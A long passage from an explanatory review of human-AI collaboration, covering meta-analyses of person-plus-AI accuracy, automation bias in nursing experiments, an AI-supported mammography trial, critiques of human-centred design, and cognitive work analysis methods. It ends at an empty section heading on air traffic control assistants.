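Some arithmetic helps to explain why. In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Suppose the AI is right with probability *A*, the person alone is right with probability *p*, and the person follows the AI in a share *R* of cases. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, uses a model of this kind. If the person follows the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, the accuracy of the combination is

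*R* × *A* + (1 − *R*) × *p*.

This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the better of the two. A combination can beat both only if the person follows the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from a single research team that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. People could have got the same result by following the AI in a random 78% of cases. When they had to classify birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Choosing at random between the AI's answers and their own could not have produced 90%, so the participants must have known something about when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging advice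 about it. That would explain the table. It would also make the odd arrangement in Bainbridge's control room look even worse, because the person has the final say on the tasks where they are worst at judging the machine.

People may also be slow to adjust to how accurate the AI is. Tajima reanalysed an experiment in which online workers predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. The workers' final answers agreed with the model in 66% of cases when they had a model that was right 80% of the time, and in 64% when they had one that was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Some of this agreement is coincidence, because workers would often have chosen the same answer anyway, but a two-point gap is still small.

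As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more workplaces will be in the situation where the combination did worst. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and physicians without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These results don't show that people should withdraw from such decisions, because the meta-analysis measured only performance on each task and left out tasks that neither party could do alone. Billings's argument for keeping a person in command was about who answers for the outcome, which these scores don't measure. The results do mean that a human veto can reduce accuracy, and that somebody should measure this effect before assuming that the veto is a safeguard.

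### Could people learn when to trust the AI?

Vaccaro and colleagues found that two popular remedies, showing the AI's confidence and explaining its output, made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think these remedies had little chance to work in the experiments. They reviewed the same 74 studies and recorded what participants could have learned. Participants typically came for one session without practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which answers were correct. Only 10 studies had conditions with this feedback.

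When participants got no feedback, the combination of person and AI tended to perform worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.17). With feedback, it tended to perform slightly better (*g* = +0.12), though the uncertainty range included no benefit and some harm. The contrast was clearer in experiments where the AI explained its output. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss (*g* = −0.31, with a 95% credible interval from −0.48 to −0.11), while explanations with feedback were associated with a probable gain (*g* = +0.30, from −0.18 to 0.48). An explanation can sound plausible even when the answer is wrong, so people may need to see some outcomes before they can tell which explanations to trust.

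This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is weak. The figure for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 of the 370 effect sizes. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues say their results are correlational. In the three studies where they could follow learning from case to case, participants came to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

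Many workplaces also provide poor feedback. An air traffic controller who accepts a suggested heading soon sees whether the aircraft stay apart, but not what would have happened without the turn. A nurse who gives early treatment after an alert may never learn whether the patient was going to deteriorate. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late or noisy feedback makes learning harder. A designer who wants to use their finding may have to create the feedback, for instance by having staff judge old cases whose outcomes are known.

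### When the advice is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of weighing the evidence oneself. It is hard to detect from average performance, because a person who always follows good advice looks like a person with good judgement, so researchers have to look at cases where the advice is wrong.

In the nursing experiment from AI Frontiers, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods had 462 participants work under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with annotations marking relevant data, and with both. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, so they had the evidence needed to disagree with the AI.

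The researchers scored participants by how much more concern they expressed about patients who turned out to be emergencies than about patients who didn't. The best predictions raised this score by 53% to 67%, while the most misleading ones lowered it by 96% to 120%. A loss can exceed 100% because the score can fall below zero. For example, if someone working alone rates emergencies 7 on average and other patients 4, their score is 3. A loss of 100% would mean that they rate both groups the same, and a loss of 120% would mean that they rate the emergencies lower than the other patients.

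Annotations did little to protect participants. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the AI's prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had. Follow-up analyses suggest that the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, and that they didn't knowingly leave the decision to the AI. If so, telling staff to stay critical may not help much.

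Other studies had similar results. Tajima describes an experiment in which 223 physicians and nurses assessed wounds for skin damage from moisture. Correct AI advice raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, and incorrect advice significantly reduced accuracy. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still accepted a model's mistakes. The evidence is less clear on whether experience protects people. In the wound experiment, staff with longer careers were less susceptible to wrong advice, but Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

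From their results, Morey and colleagues derive two minimum requirements for evaluating AI in safety-critical work, as Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) reports:

1. Evaluate people and AI together, not separately.
2. Test them across the full range of AI performance, from strong to weak.

They call their method *joint activity testing*. A hospital using it would choose some test cases because the software handles them badly, give them to nurses along with the software's output, and report these results separately, since an average can hide the harm. If, to use round numbers from the experiment, the software helps by 60% in nine cases out of ten and hurts by 110% in the tenth, the average is a gain of 43%. A hospital that saw only the average would buy the software without knowing that its nurses get the tenth case backwards.

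Such tests are slow and expensive compared with running software on old records, but Rayo considers them necessary even for a design that follows the group's own heuristics. The nursing experiment is limited because most participants were students and they had no colleagues to consult. The alert at Stanford, which brings a nurse and a physician together to talk, seems to have helped patients. The experiment also can't show how often misleading predictions occur on a real ward or how many of them a second person would catch.

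### Letting AI decide how many people look

In most of these experiments, the AI and the person both judged every case, and the person then reconciled the two answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that many would have gone better if the AI had done only the parts where it clearly outperformed the person. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance. Their combined result was positive (*g* = +0.22) but far too uncertain to establish a benefit.

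Breast screening offers a much larger test of a related idea. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

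Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard procedure. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The main question was whether more cancers would be diagnosed between screening rounds with AI. The rate was 12% lower, at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be chance, but the researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher, and the confidence interval (from 35% lower to 18% higher) met that goal. Sánchez notes that the AI procedure also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

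The AI here has real control, because its score determines whether a second radiologist reads the scan. Nobody has to agree with each score, and at least one radiologist still reads every scan. This avoids part of the difficulty in the nursing experiment. But a radiologist who knows that a scan has a low score might still look less carefully, and Sánchez cites smaller experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI had missed a cancer. The trial suggests that the benefits outweighed any such effect. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from assigning readers and how much from the help with detection, because women in the AI group got both.

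When a clinic divides work by score, the allocation also depends on the software version. In the same comparison of versions, the older one gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, about 13% of those cancers would have had a single reader with the older version and about 6% with the newer. An update can therefore change who gets a second reader without anyone at the clinic deciding that it should. Someone at the clinic needs the authority to approve updates and the means to check their effect.

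### Which findings still apply to current AI?

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, question whether the classical findings hold for generative AI. Designers of a cockpit or control room could automate one of Parasuraman's four stages and leave the others to people, whereas generative AI automates all four at once, on almost any subject, for nearly a billion people with no training in its use. Pak and colleagues say that researchers established the classical effects only in trained operators and bounded domains, so the effects might persist, grow or change in kind. "Trained" overstates the preparation of many people in the lumberjack studies, who were students with a few hours' practice, but they had at least learned one task on one machine.

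The lumberjack effect looks especially hard to transfer to chatbots. Researchers measured it by taking automation away and watching people return to manual work. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a contract may never have been able to write one, and so would have no manual work to return to. Bainbridge worried that people's skills would fade, but here the worry is that people never acquire them, which experiments on breakdowns don't measure. Findings on complacency may transfer better, because people have little reason to check a fluent answer that is usually right. But an operator can learn over months where a particular autopilot is weak, whereas a chatbot's success with one request may reveal little about the next.

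Vaccaro's averages, −0.23 and +0.19, are not good estimates for today's systems. The experiments ended in mid-2023, and about 85% of the results concerned choices among fixed options. Only about 10% concerned open-ended content, which is much of what people now use AI for. The finding that performance depends on which party is stronger is more likely to last, because the arithmetic behind it holds for any AI whose advice a person can accept or reject.

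People's opinions of how much AI helps them are a poor substitute for new measurements. AI Frontiers cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing they had been 20% faster. The slowdown applies to tools from mid-2025 and earlier, but developers may well misjudge newer tools too, because they seldom see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

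Direct evidence is still scarce for many of the people who now work with AI. Tajima calculated that AI would need to be about 89% accurate for a novice nurse to use it safely for complex decisions, with errors kept below 10%. The data on how far people rely on AI came from three experiments in which online workers predicted the outcomes of speed dates, so Tajima presents the 89% as an illustration, not as a standard for nursing.

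## Why might human-centred design fall short?

People who argue about human-centred design often mean different things by it. It can be a value, the belief that technology should serve people and strengthen their abilities instead of replacing them. It can also be a unit of analysis, usually one user and one product, or a set of methods, such as observing users and building and testing prototypes. Someone can hold the value without accepting the rest. For example, a designer who cares about nurses may still think that watching one nurse use one screen is a poor way to find out why an alert goes wrong.

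Shneiderman's early opponents disagreed with him about how to serve people. In Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls public debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes, a professor at the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that would take the initiative based on their users' interests, whereas Shneiderman wanted software that users understood and controlled. Most later critics share his concern for people but doubt that human-centred design's usual unit of analysis and methods are good enough once machines make decisions.

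### One person and one machine

Fighting a wildfire involves many teams in different places, using many machines, some of them automated. In *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, Naikar and colleagues (2023) point out that the standard models of automation, such as the ten levels of automation, describe only one person and one machine working on one well-defined task. Researchers widely regard these models as human-centred, but Naikar and colleagues think they may cause as much trouble as designs that start from the technology.

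The argument that human-centred design falls short depends on two claims about complex work. The first is that no single person does it. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation aboard a US Navy ship and found that it took ten people, none of whom could be said to have determined the ship's progress alone. The second is that tasks affect each other and change with the situation, so a design that suits one task under fixed conditions will be brittle. In a study of military transport scheduling, the options the software generated were usually obsolete, because circumstances had changed or the commander had new priorities. The software was more useful when planners could adjust what it searched for and add their own options. They then considered a wider range of solutions than they might have found alone. This arrangement doesn't fit on a scale that records only whether the person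 or the computer produces the options.

Defenders can reply that human-centred design is not limited to pairs. The context of use in ISO 9241-210 already includes the organisational setting. Guy Boy, an aerospace engineer who has worked on human-centred design for decades, goes further in his position paper *Human-centered design of complex systems*, which uses a model with five elements: artefact, user, task, organisation and situation.

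This reply is convincing about what the approach permits, but less so about what designers do. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) finds that research on human-centred AI mainly addresses individual workplaces and mostly fails to consider the organisation systematically. Designers can also take account of an organisation without redesigning it. At St. Rose hospital, for example, a protocol turned the sepsis alert into an order for fluids. A team could accurately record that protocol as part of the nurses' surroundings and design an excellent alert to go with it, without changing the protocol, which was the dangerous part.

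Naikar and colleagues criticise human-centred design for its unit of analysis. They want designers to study the whole work system, using a method called cognitive work analysis. Their evidence that complex work involves many people and machines is strong because it comes from field studies in several industries. They have much less evidence that their approach produces better human-AI systems, because their worked example is hypothetical.

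### Usable products that are hard to work with

A marathon runner's resting heart rate can be below the alarm threshold in many hospitals, so the alarm keeps going off. Even if the alarm is easy to hear, read and silence, a nurse may still not know whether anything is wrong. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) use this example in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* to explain why a display should put a reading in context, here by showing the runner's normal heart rate.

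They also criticise usability heuristics more broadly. These are the rules of thumb that experts use to inspect a design, and they argue that the rules mostly cover actions and responses, such as whether a user can find a command and see that it worked. When a machine also interprets the situation, people need help to notice events, make sense of them, adapt, look at a problem from another perspective and coordinate with everyone else involved, including the machine. The rules hardly cover these needs.

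The nursing experiment that Morey and Rayo ran with David Woods suggests that usability can work against these needs. A red bar made the AI's prediction very easy to see, and a less prominent display might have done less damage when the prediction was misleading.

A defender of human-centred design could answer that it calls for tests with users as well as inspection with heuristics, and that a test that included misleading predictions would have revealed the problem. Jalaeian and colleagues also don't ask anyone to abandon usability. They call their fourteen heuristics an extension of the existing ones, and one of the fourteen is that designers should defer to people.

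They also developed the heuristics in a human-centred way, treating designers as the users and testing the heuristics with them. After reviewing 120 articles, they gave a first version to eight practitioners, who used it to evaluate five designs. They revised it, had thirteen other practitioners each evaluate two technologies with the new version, and then revised it again. The criticism therefore seems to be about gaps in the current methods, which better methods can fill. However, both rounds tested whether practitioners could apply the heuristics, not whether people work better with machines that satisfy them.

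### Failures of coordination

Avi Harel, an Israeli engineer who specialises in operating errors, thinks that studying users directs attention to the wrong kind of failure. In *Operation Design in the 5th Industrial Revolution*, Harel (2025) compares the human-centred approach, which looks for failures of human perception, decision and action, with the systems engineering approach, which also looks for cases where parts of a system act on different assumptions about the situation.

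Harel (2026) argues in *STPD* that most of the famous mode errors are really failures of coordination between the controller, meaning whoever or whatever gives the commands, and the device that carries them out. One example is a friendly-fire accident at Kandahar in 2001. A GPS unit held the coordinates of a Taliban target. Replacing its battery reset the unit to navigation mode, and it then gave its own position instead of the target's. Human factors researchers would call this a mode error. The unit had no representation of the task, so it could not detect that navigation mode was wrong for an air strike.

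The diagnosis affects the remedy. Asking why nobody noticed the change will probably lead a designer to improve the display or the training, while asking why the unit could enter navigation mode during a strike may lead them to prevent it from doing so. Harel prefers the second approach and proposes that systems keep an explicit record of the current task and enforce the modes that suit it.

Harel and Zonnenshain, in *Engineering the HSI*, add the more practical complaint that usability tests are good at checking routine procedures but poor at finding rare events. They begin with a clothes dryer that wouldn't start. The owners were about to call a technician when they noticed that they had set the delay instead of the drying time. The dryer had clear icons and few controls, and the owners had used it before without trouble. Similarly, a usability test of the GPS unit would have exposed its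 flaw only if someone had thought to change the battery halfway through. Harel and Zonnenshain therefore want test equipment that can simulate faults and other rare situations.

Harel is somewhat unfair to human factors research when he says it assumes operators must keep the mode matched to the task. Billings, for example, wanted pilots and automation to monitor each other. In *HCD harmful?*, Norman calls error analysis "the sweet spot for improvement" and urges designers to work out in detail what should happen when things go wrong. Some human-centred designers do look for coordination failures.

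The complaint about rare events is harder to answer, because observation mostly shows what usually happens. A team has to imagine a failure before it can stage one, and users may not be able to imagine it either. But Harel's evidence has a similar weakness. He reinterprets accidents whose causes are already known, which doesn't show that his approach would have found those causes in advance.

Harel and Zonnenshain argue, more persuasively in some places than others, that user-centred design has limits. Their better point is that its methods need to be combined with others that examine the machine and its connections. They also claim that analysing the human factors is redundant when a car brakes automatically, since the car doesn't need to determine whether the driver or the road caused the danger. This goes much too far, because a designer still has to know how drivers will react to sudden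 braking and whether they will start paying less attention because of it. The paper itself lists user-centred design first among its practices for preventing such situations.

### When the machine changes the work

Don Norman had done as much as anyone to popularise human-centred design, so his criticism of it in *Human-Centered Design Considered Harmful* (2005) caused a stir. He objects to the principle that technology should adapt to people and never the reverse. He says people have adapted to clocks, writing and violins, none of which would pass a human-centred review. People also change as they use a product, so Norman calls the individual "a moving target". Beginners become experts who need a different interface, and a successful product attracts uses that nobody planned.

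Norman's alternative is activity-centred design. An activity is a group of tasks that belong together. Replying to an email is a task, while catching up on the day's correspondence is an activity that also involves checking a calendar, looking things up and being interrupted. He thought human-centred designers were producing excellent individual screens but neglecting the sequences of work that connected them.

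He was writing about phones and office software, but his argument applies more strongly to machines that make decisions. Suppose a team studies air traffic controllers carefully and then designs software to take over their scanning for conflicts. The team has fitted the software to a job that the software will eliminate. This is another form of Dekker and Woods's objection to function allocation.

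Andrews (2005) soon replied to Norman's examples in *what adapts?*, noting that clocks, writing and musical instruments are all very old and that people needed many centuries of effort to master them. They are poor evidence that designers can leave the adapting to users. A hospital that installs a new alarm, for example, needs its nurses to be able to use it within a month.

Anne Miller, a human factors researcher, raised a more fundamental objection in *Human-Centered Design 99% bad* (Miller, 2005). She describes activity as the interaction between people's needs and capabilities and the possibilities and constraints of their environment. She wants designers to make those possibilities and constraints visible so that people can create activities to suit their own circumstances. If she is right, the activity changes too, and fitting a machine to today's activity has the same problem as fitting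 it to today's user.

The best defence of human-centred design here is that it is iterative. A team that returns six months after installing the software will see how the controllers' work has changed and can revise the design. This answers Norman's criticism only if the team does return. Harel and Zonnenshain say that usability work has traditionally concentrated on marketing and initial operation, and want it to continue for as long as the system is in use. Continuing it seems especially important for AI, since an update can change what the machine does without any change to the screen.

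Norman also warned against listening to users too much, because software that accommodates every request becomes complicated and incoherent. The METR study provides some support for this, since its developers misjudged whether AI tools were helping them. But UC Davis nurses asked sensible questions about the chest sensor. Norman accepts that ignoring users can lead to "horror stories" unless the person in charge has a clear vision of the product. It would be safer to take users' questions seriously and measure their performance separately.

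Norman's disagreement with human-centred design was fairly small. His original column credits it with better usability, fewer errors and faster learning. After an estimated 500 comments and blog posts, by his count, he explained that he still wanted products to fit human needs but objected to methods that had become too narrow. In 2006 he compared organising a design by activity with organising it by topic, the traditional human-centred approach, and concluded that "Both are needed."

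### When the person cannot decide

A rule that the human always has the final say works only if the human is able to make decisions. Harel and Zonnenshain mention pilots who lose consciousness under high acceleration. The pilot still has full authority over the aircraft but cannot use it. In their example, the system should detect this and activate automatic ground collision avoidance.

People can also be conscious and attentive but unable to judge in time. Naikar and colleagues cite Go and chess grandmasters who could not tell whether a computer's move was ingenious or a mistake, at least not quickly enough. They conclude that approval or veto by a person may not work for such decisions, which undermines levels 2 to 6 of the automation scale. But they don't recommend levels 7 to 10 either, because AI systems also fail and make things up.

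Few defenders of human-centred design hold the rule in such an absolute form. Shneiderman, for instance, accepts airbags, pacemakers and reverse-thrust locks. People still control these devices, but they do so in advance, by designing, testing and approving them. This answer works well where everyone agrees beforehand on what should happen. Hardly anyone would object to a machine that keeps an unconscious pilot from hitting the ground. The answer is weaker for the grandmasters' problem, because nobody can approve a surprising move before the machine has found it.

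A system that saves an unconscious pilot's life serves the pilot better than one that waits for a command, so it is consistent with the value behind human-centred design. It conflicts with a rule that people often derive from that value, which is that the human should always have final authority. The rule fails here because authority should not exceed ability, and an unconscious pilot cannot fly the aircraft. It is much harder to say when a machine should overrule someone who is awake and disagrees.

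### How much can human-centred design absorb?

Wei Xu, a human factors researcher, thinks human-centred design can be extended to deal with most of these problems. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, accepts that AI changes the relationship between people and machines. Unlike a washing machine, which waits for instructions and follows fixed rules, an AI system can take the initiative, behave unpredictably and monitor its user's state, so Xu regards it as a potential collaborator. Shneiderman dislikes this idea, and Xu acknowledges his concern that it could lead to a loss of human control. Xu would allow collaboration on the condition that people keep the leading role and final authority.

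Xu, Gao and Dainoff (2025), in *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)*, turn this position into a method. They developed it from a review of 125 publications, and it has five parts:

- a hierarchy that translates broad goals into principles, guidelines and finally measurable requirements for a product
- a collection of approaches and methods, including ways to keep AI controllable by people
- a process that covers the whole life of an AI system
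- a plan for collaboration between disciplines
- several levels of design, from a single person with an AI system up to networks of such systems and the society around them

The levels address Naikar's criticism, and Xu and colleagues concede that current practice focuses on individual human-AI systems. The process addresses the moving target that Norman describes, as long as teams continue it after release. Adding methods from other disciplines could also help with the gaps that Jalaeian and Harel describe.

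Xu thus defends human-centred design largely by accepting its critics' points. The extended approach keeps the same value but takes a much larger unit of analysis and uses more methods. It therefore has a lot in common with the alternatives, and whether to keep the name is a minor matter. A more serious difficulty is that teams which already skip interviews with nurses are unlikely to analyse an entire network of organisations. Xu and colleagues tried their framework in a case study of people sharing the driving with an autonomous vehicle. Such a study can show that designers are able to apply the framework, but not that it produces better results than another method.

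The condition that people retain final authority also needs more work. Xu's collaborative machine could detect that a driver had passed out, since he describes it as able to monitor the user's physical state, but the condition doesn't settle who may then steer the car. Xu could borrow Shneiderman's answer and let people decide in advance, although "final authority" would then mean the authority to write the rules as well as to overrule the machine.

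Boy responds by placing human-centred design within a larger field called human systems integration, which brings human considerations into every part of a system's engineering, including staffing, training, health and safety. In *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, Boy (2022) traces how the study of people in aerospace moved from physical and medical questions to cognitive ones in the 1980s, and then to complexity and organisations from the early 2000s. He now describes human systems integration as a "multi-agent research field", meaning that it studies several agents together rather than one operator at one set of controls.

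In *Enabling Seamless Operation*, Harel (2026) uses the same larger field but gives human-centred design a much smaller role in it. Harel makes human-centred designers responsible for the user interface, and human systems integration responsible for the rules of normal operation and the response to exceptions. This clear division of labour could leave the people who know the users best with no say in decisions such as whether an alert should trigger treatment. Boy's model, which includes the organisation and the situation, would also involve them in those decisions.

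## How is work analysed when person and machine form one system?

While Hutchins was studying navigation on a US Navy ship, its gyrocompass failed, and the crew considerably changed how they divided the work. Hutchins had recorded who did what, with which instrument and when, as the crew worked out the ship's position. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* points out that this record doesn't cover what the crew did after the failure.

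The unit of analysis affects what a designer looks for, and several research traditions give different advice about what to look for. For example, when a ship's navigator loses the use of a compass, an analyst who studies only the navigator and the compass sees a person without an instrument, but one who studies the whole ship sees a group that still has to find its position and may have other ways of doing so.

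### What should a designer look for?

Hutchins's theory of *distributed cognition* treats thinking as something that people do together, using their tools and surroundings. A designer who accepts this theory looks for where people and equipment hold information and how it moves between them. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* describes a hypothetical ambulance control room where a dispatcher overhears a colleague mention a blocked road and warns a driver. Overhearing helps this system find routes, but it is unlikely to appear on a list of the system's functions. Giving every dispatcher a headset might stop it without anyone noticing.

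Erik Hollnagel and David Woods are more interested in what the whole system achieves. They define a cognitive system, roughly, as anything that can change its behaviour based on experience to keep a situation under control. A person or a machine can be one, and people and machines working together form a *joint cognitive system*. The designer should check whether this joint system stays in control when conditions change. Suppose the ambulance software responds to a heart attack by assigning the nearest crew trained in resuscitation. A dispatcher notices that a first-aid crew is closer and sends both. A designer following Hollnagel and Woods would care much more about how soon the patient got useful help than about whether the dispatcher had accepted the software's suggestion.

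*Self-organisation* means that a group's division of work changes through its members' own actions, without a plan or a central decision. Naikar and Elix (2016) describe two field studies of it in *Integrated System Design*. On US Navy aircraft carriers, a strict hierarchy usually governs the work, but during complex operations lower-ranked sailors with the necessary information make critical decisions without approval. In a large US fire department, senior officers deferred to whoever had the most relevant expertise, while the formal ranks stayed the same.

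Firefighters there also broke rules. One procedure prohibits teams from attacking a fire from opposite sides, because one team can push the fire into the other. But a firefighter described a case where attacking from opposite sides was the main tactic. The department accepted such improvisation if it served the organisation's goals and was unlikely to hurt anyone. On this view, the designer's job is to find the limits that hold in every situation and avoid building equipment that adds unnecessary ones.

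These ideas don't fit together perfectly. Someone who always treats person and machine as a single unit cannot work out who needs which screen. Research on joint cognitive systems has also been better at describing how people work than at providing design methods. Naikar and colleagues therefore turn to *cognitive work analysis*, a method that Jens Rasmussen and colleagues developed and Kim Vicente later set out in a textbook.

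### Analysing the work before the workers

Many methods of analysing work either prescribe how people should do a job or describe how they do it now. Both tie the analysis to familiar events and existing equipment, which is a problem when nobody has used the new software yet. Analysts using cognitive work analysis start with constraints, the limits on effective work that apply in every situation, and then examine which ways of working remain possible.

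A hypothetical wildfire moving towards a town can illustrate the method. An incident commander and a deputy direct the response from a command post, where a dispatcher assigns crews. An observer watches from a helicopter, and crew leaders work on the ground. The team has three AI tools. One maps the edge of the fire from a drone's infrared camera, one forecasts where the fire will spread, and one suggests routes for the crews.

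In the first step, *work domain analysis*, the analyst describes the purposes of the work and the means available, without including any of these actors. The description usually has five levels. The top level is the overall purpose, which is to protect people and property. The second contains priorities, such as crew safety and saving water, and the third contains functions, such as tracking the fire and moving crews. The lowest two contain physical processes and objects, including roads, radios and a river. Links between levels show what each thing is for. The river, for instance, supplies water and may also slow the fire, whether or not anyone has planned for it.

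In *activity analysis*, the analyst works out what the system has to do in recurring situations, such as the first hour of a fire or an evacuation. The analyst turns each decision into a set of questions about the fire: what is happening, what the options are, what could happen next and whether the current action is working. Choosing a safe route, for example, requires knowing where the edge of the fire is, but the analyst still doesn't specify who needs to know it.

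*Strategies analysis* covers the different ways of doing each activity. Someone could find the edge of the fire by checking an infrared image, looking down from the air, using reports from the ground, or estimating from the wind and the last known position. Analysts include strategies that people avoid as too much effort, such as comparing hundreds of possible routes, because software might make them practical.

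The analyst does not consider who could do the work until the fourth step, *social organisation and cooperation analysis*. The last step, *competencies analysis*, identifies the abilities those people or machines would need. Some tasks call for practised skill, some for following rules and others for reasoning about an unfamiliar problem. For example, a crew leader who might have to report the fire's position must be able to estimate it through smoke, and software that might have to use the report needs a way to accept it.

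### Who could do it, and who should?

Naikar and Elix use six criteria to rule actors out of a task: compliance with regulations, safety and reliability, access to information or controls, coordination, competence and workload. An actor drops out only if the limit applies in every situation. For the wildfire, part of the result might look like this:

| Task | Who could do it | Who could not |
|---|---|---|
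| Locate the edge of the fire | Mapping software, helicopter observer, crew leaders nearby | Commander and dispatcher, who cannot see the fire |
| Forecast its spread | Forecasting software, commander | Dispatcher, who has no training in fire behaviour |
| Choose a crew's route | Routing software, dispatcher, crew leader | Mapping software, which has no data on roads |
| Order an evacuation | Commander, deputy | Any of the software, because in this example the law requires an official |

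The table separates authority from ability. The software is not permitted to order an evacuation, however good its forecasts are, while the dispatcher lacks the training to forecast the fire. A change in the law would give the software that permission, and a course might teach the dispatcher to forecast.

The table also leaves open who will do each task on the day. Naikar and Elix give an example from their work on a future maritime surveillance aircraft for the Royal Australian Air Force. Only people at a window can look for targets by eye, and the aircraft has four stations with windows. With one person at each, there are 15 ways to assign the job, because any one or more of the four can do it (2⁴ − 1 = 15). If an electrical fault disables the sensors, the crew can put several people at each window, which adds more options.

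A rough count gave about 10²⁷ possible arrangements across all the tasks on the aircraft. Designers only need to make sure that each station has the information and controls for every task someone there could take on, so they don't have to examine the arrangements one by one.

### What happens when the drone's link fails?

Suppose the wildfire team had fixed its allocation in advance. The mapping software locates the fire, the forecasting software uses the map, the routing software uses the forecast, and the dispatcher passes the routes to the crews. Then the drone loses its data link and the map stops updating, but the forecasting software keeps calculating from the last position it received. If the fire has moved faster than expected, the routing software may send a crew along a road that is already burning, even if each person and tool is doing its own job properly. The helicopter observer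 can see that the road is burning but has no way to correct the map.

A team that had mapped the alternatives would know beforehand that the observer and the crew leaders can also locate the fire. It could then build a forecasting tool that accepts positions entered by hand and shows how old they are. It could also give the observer a radio channel to the dispatcher and train crew leaders to report positions in a usable form. When the link fails, the observer calls in the fire's position and the dispatcher enters it. If smoke then grounds the helicopter, the crew leaders can report the position instead. If the forecasting software fails as well, the commander can make a rougher estimate.

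An ordinary contingency plan could name the helicopter as the drone's backup, and it would handle that one failure just as well and cost less. Mapping is more useful for combinations of failures that nobody thought to list. But it only helps if the organisation pays for the extra displays, radio channels and training, most of which will go unused on a normal day.

Flexibility also creates a risk, because when several people can do a task, each may assume somebody else is doing it. The dispatcher who enters positions also has less time for the crews. Coordination and workload are among the six criteria, but Naikar and Elix acknowledge that they often rule nothing out in advance, since people may accept a heavy load for a while if the situation demands it. So the team still needs a quick way to settle who has taken over a task and to tell everyone else.

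The software should make its own failure easy to understand. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg start from an arrangement where person and automation work in parallel at different levels, for example with one handling goals and the other plans. When the automation can no longer manage alone, it should consult the person in terms that suit the person's level. The commander could then read that nobody is tracking the fire north of the town, which is more useful than an error code from the drone.

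### Following control from moment to moment

A map of who could do what doesn't show how control moves during an actual episode. For that, Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, propose the *joint control framework*. The analyst first lists the processes that need controlling and the people and machines that control them. The next step is to identify the levels of abstraction at which they exchange information and commands. There are six levels, shown here with examples from air traffic control:

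| Level | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | Two aircraft are in conflict |
| 5. Effects | Overall goals | Traffic should be safe and efficient |
| 4. Values | Measures and trade-offs | Congestion, or the controller's workload |
| 3. Generic | Standard plans and procedures | Taking over an aircraft from another sector |
| 2. Implementation | A plan applied to this case | A particular turn for a particular aircraft |
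| 1. Physical | Objects and their state | An aircraft's position, altitude and speed |

Finally, the analyst plots the episode on a chart with six horizontal lines, one for each level, and time running from left to right. Lundberg and Johansson call this chart, which looks a little like sheet music, a score. Marks on the lines show when a person or machine receives information, makes a decision or acts.

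Their first example comes from a control tower simulator. A controller reads an aircraft's position and call sign from a radar display (level 1) and recognises that it is ready to land (level 6). The controller then checks the wind, scans the runway by eye and gives clearance. Nearly all the information arrives at level 1, so the controller has to work out what it means. Their second example is a design for managing drones over a city. The operator sees congestion on a coloured map and sets a limit on it, both at level 4, and the software decides which drones may take off.

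The second operator has an easier task until something looks wrong. If the operator doubts the software's choices, they can approve or refuse drones individually, but they are then acting at level 1 while still trying to control congestion at level 4, and they have to predict how each drone will affect the total. The score shows this as a vertical gap between the decision and the action. Designers can use such gaps to find places where a person needs more help. The ten levels of automation would not reveal these gaps, because they describe how much the machine does and omit the kind of information the person has to work with.

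### A digital assistant for air traffic controllers

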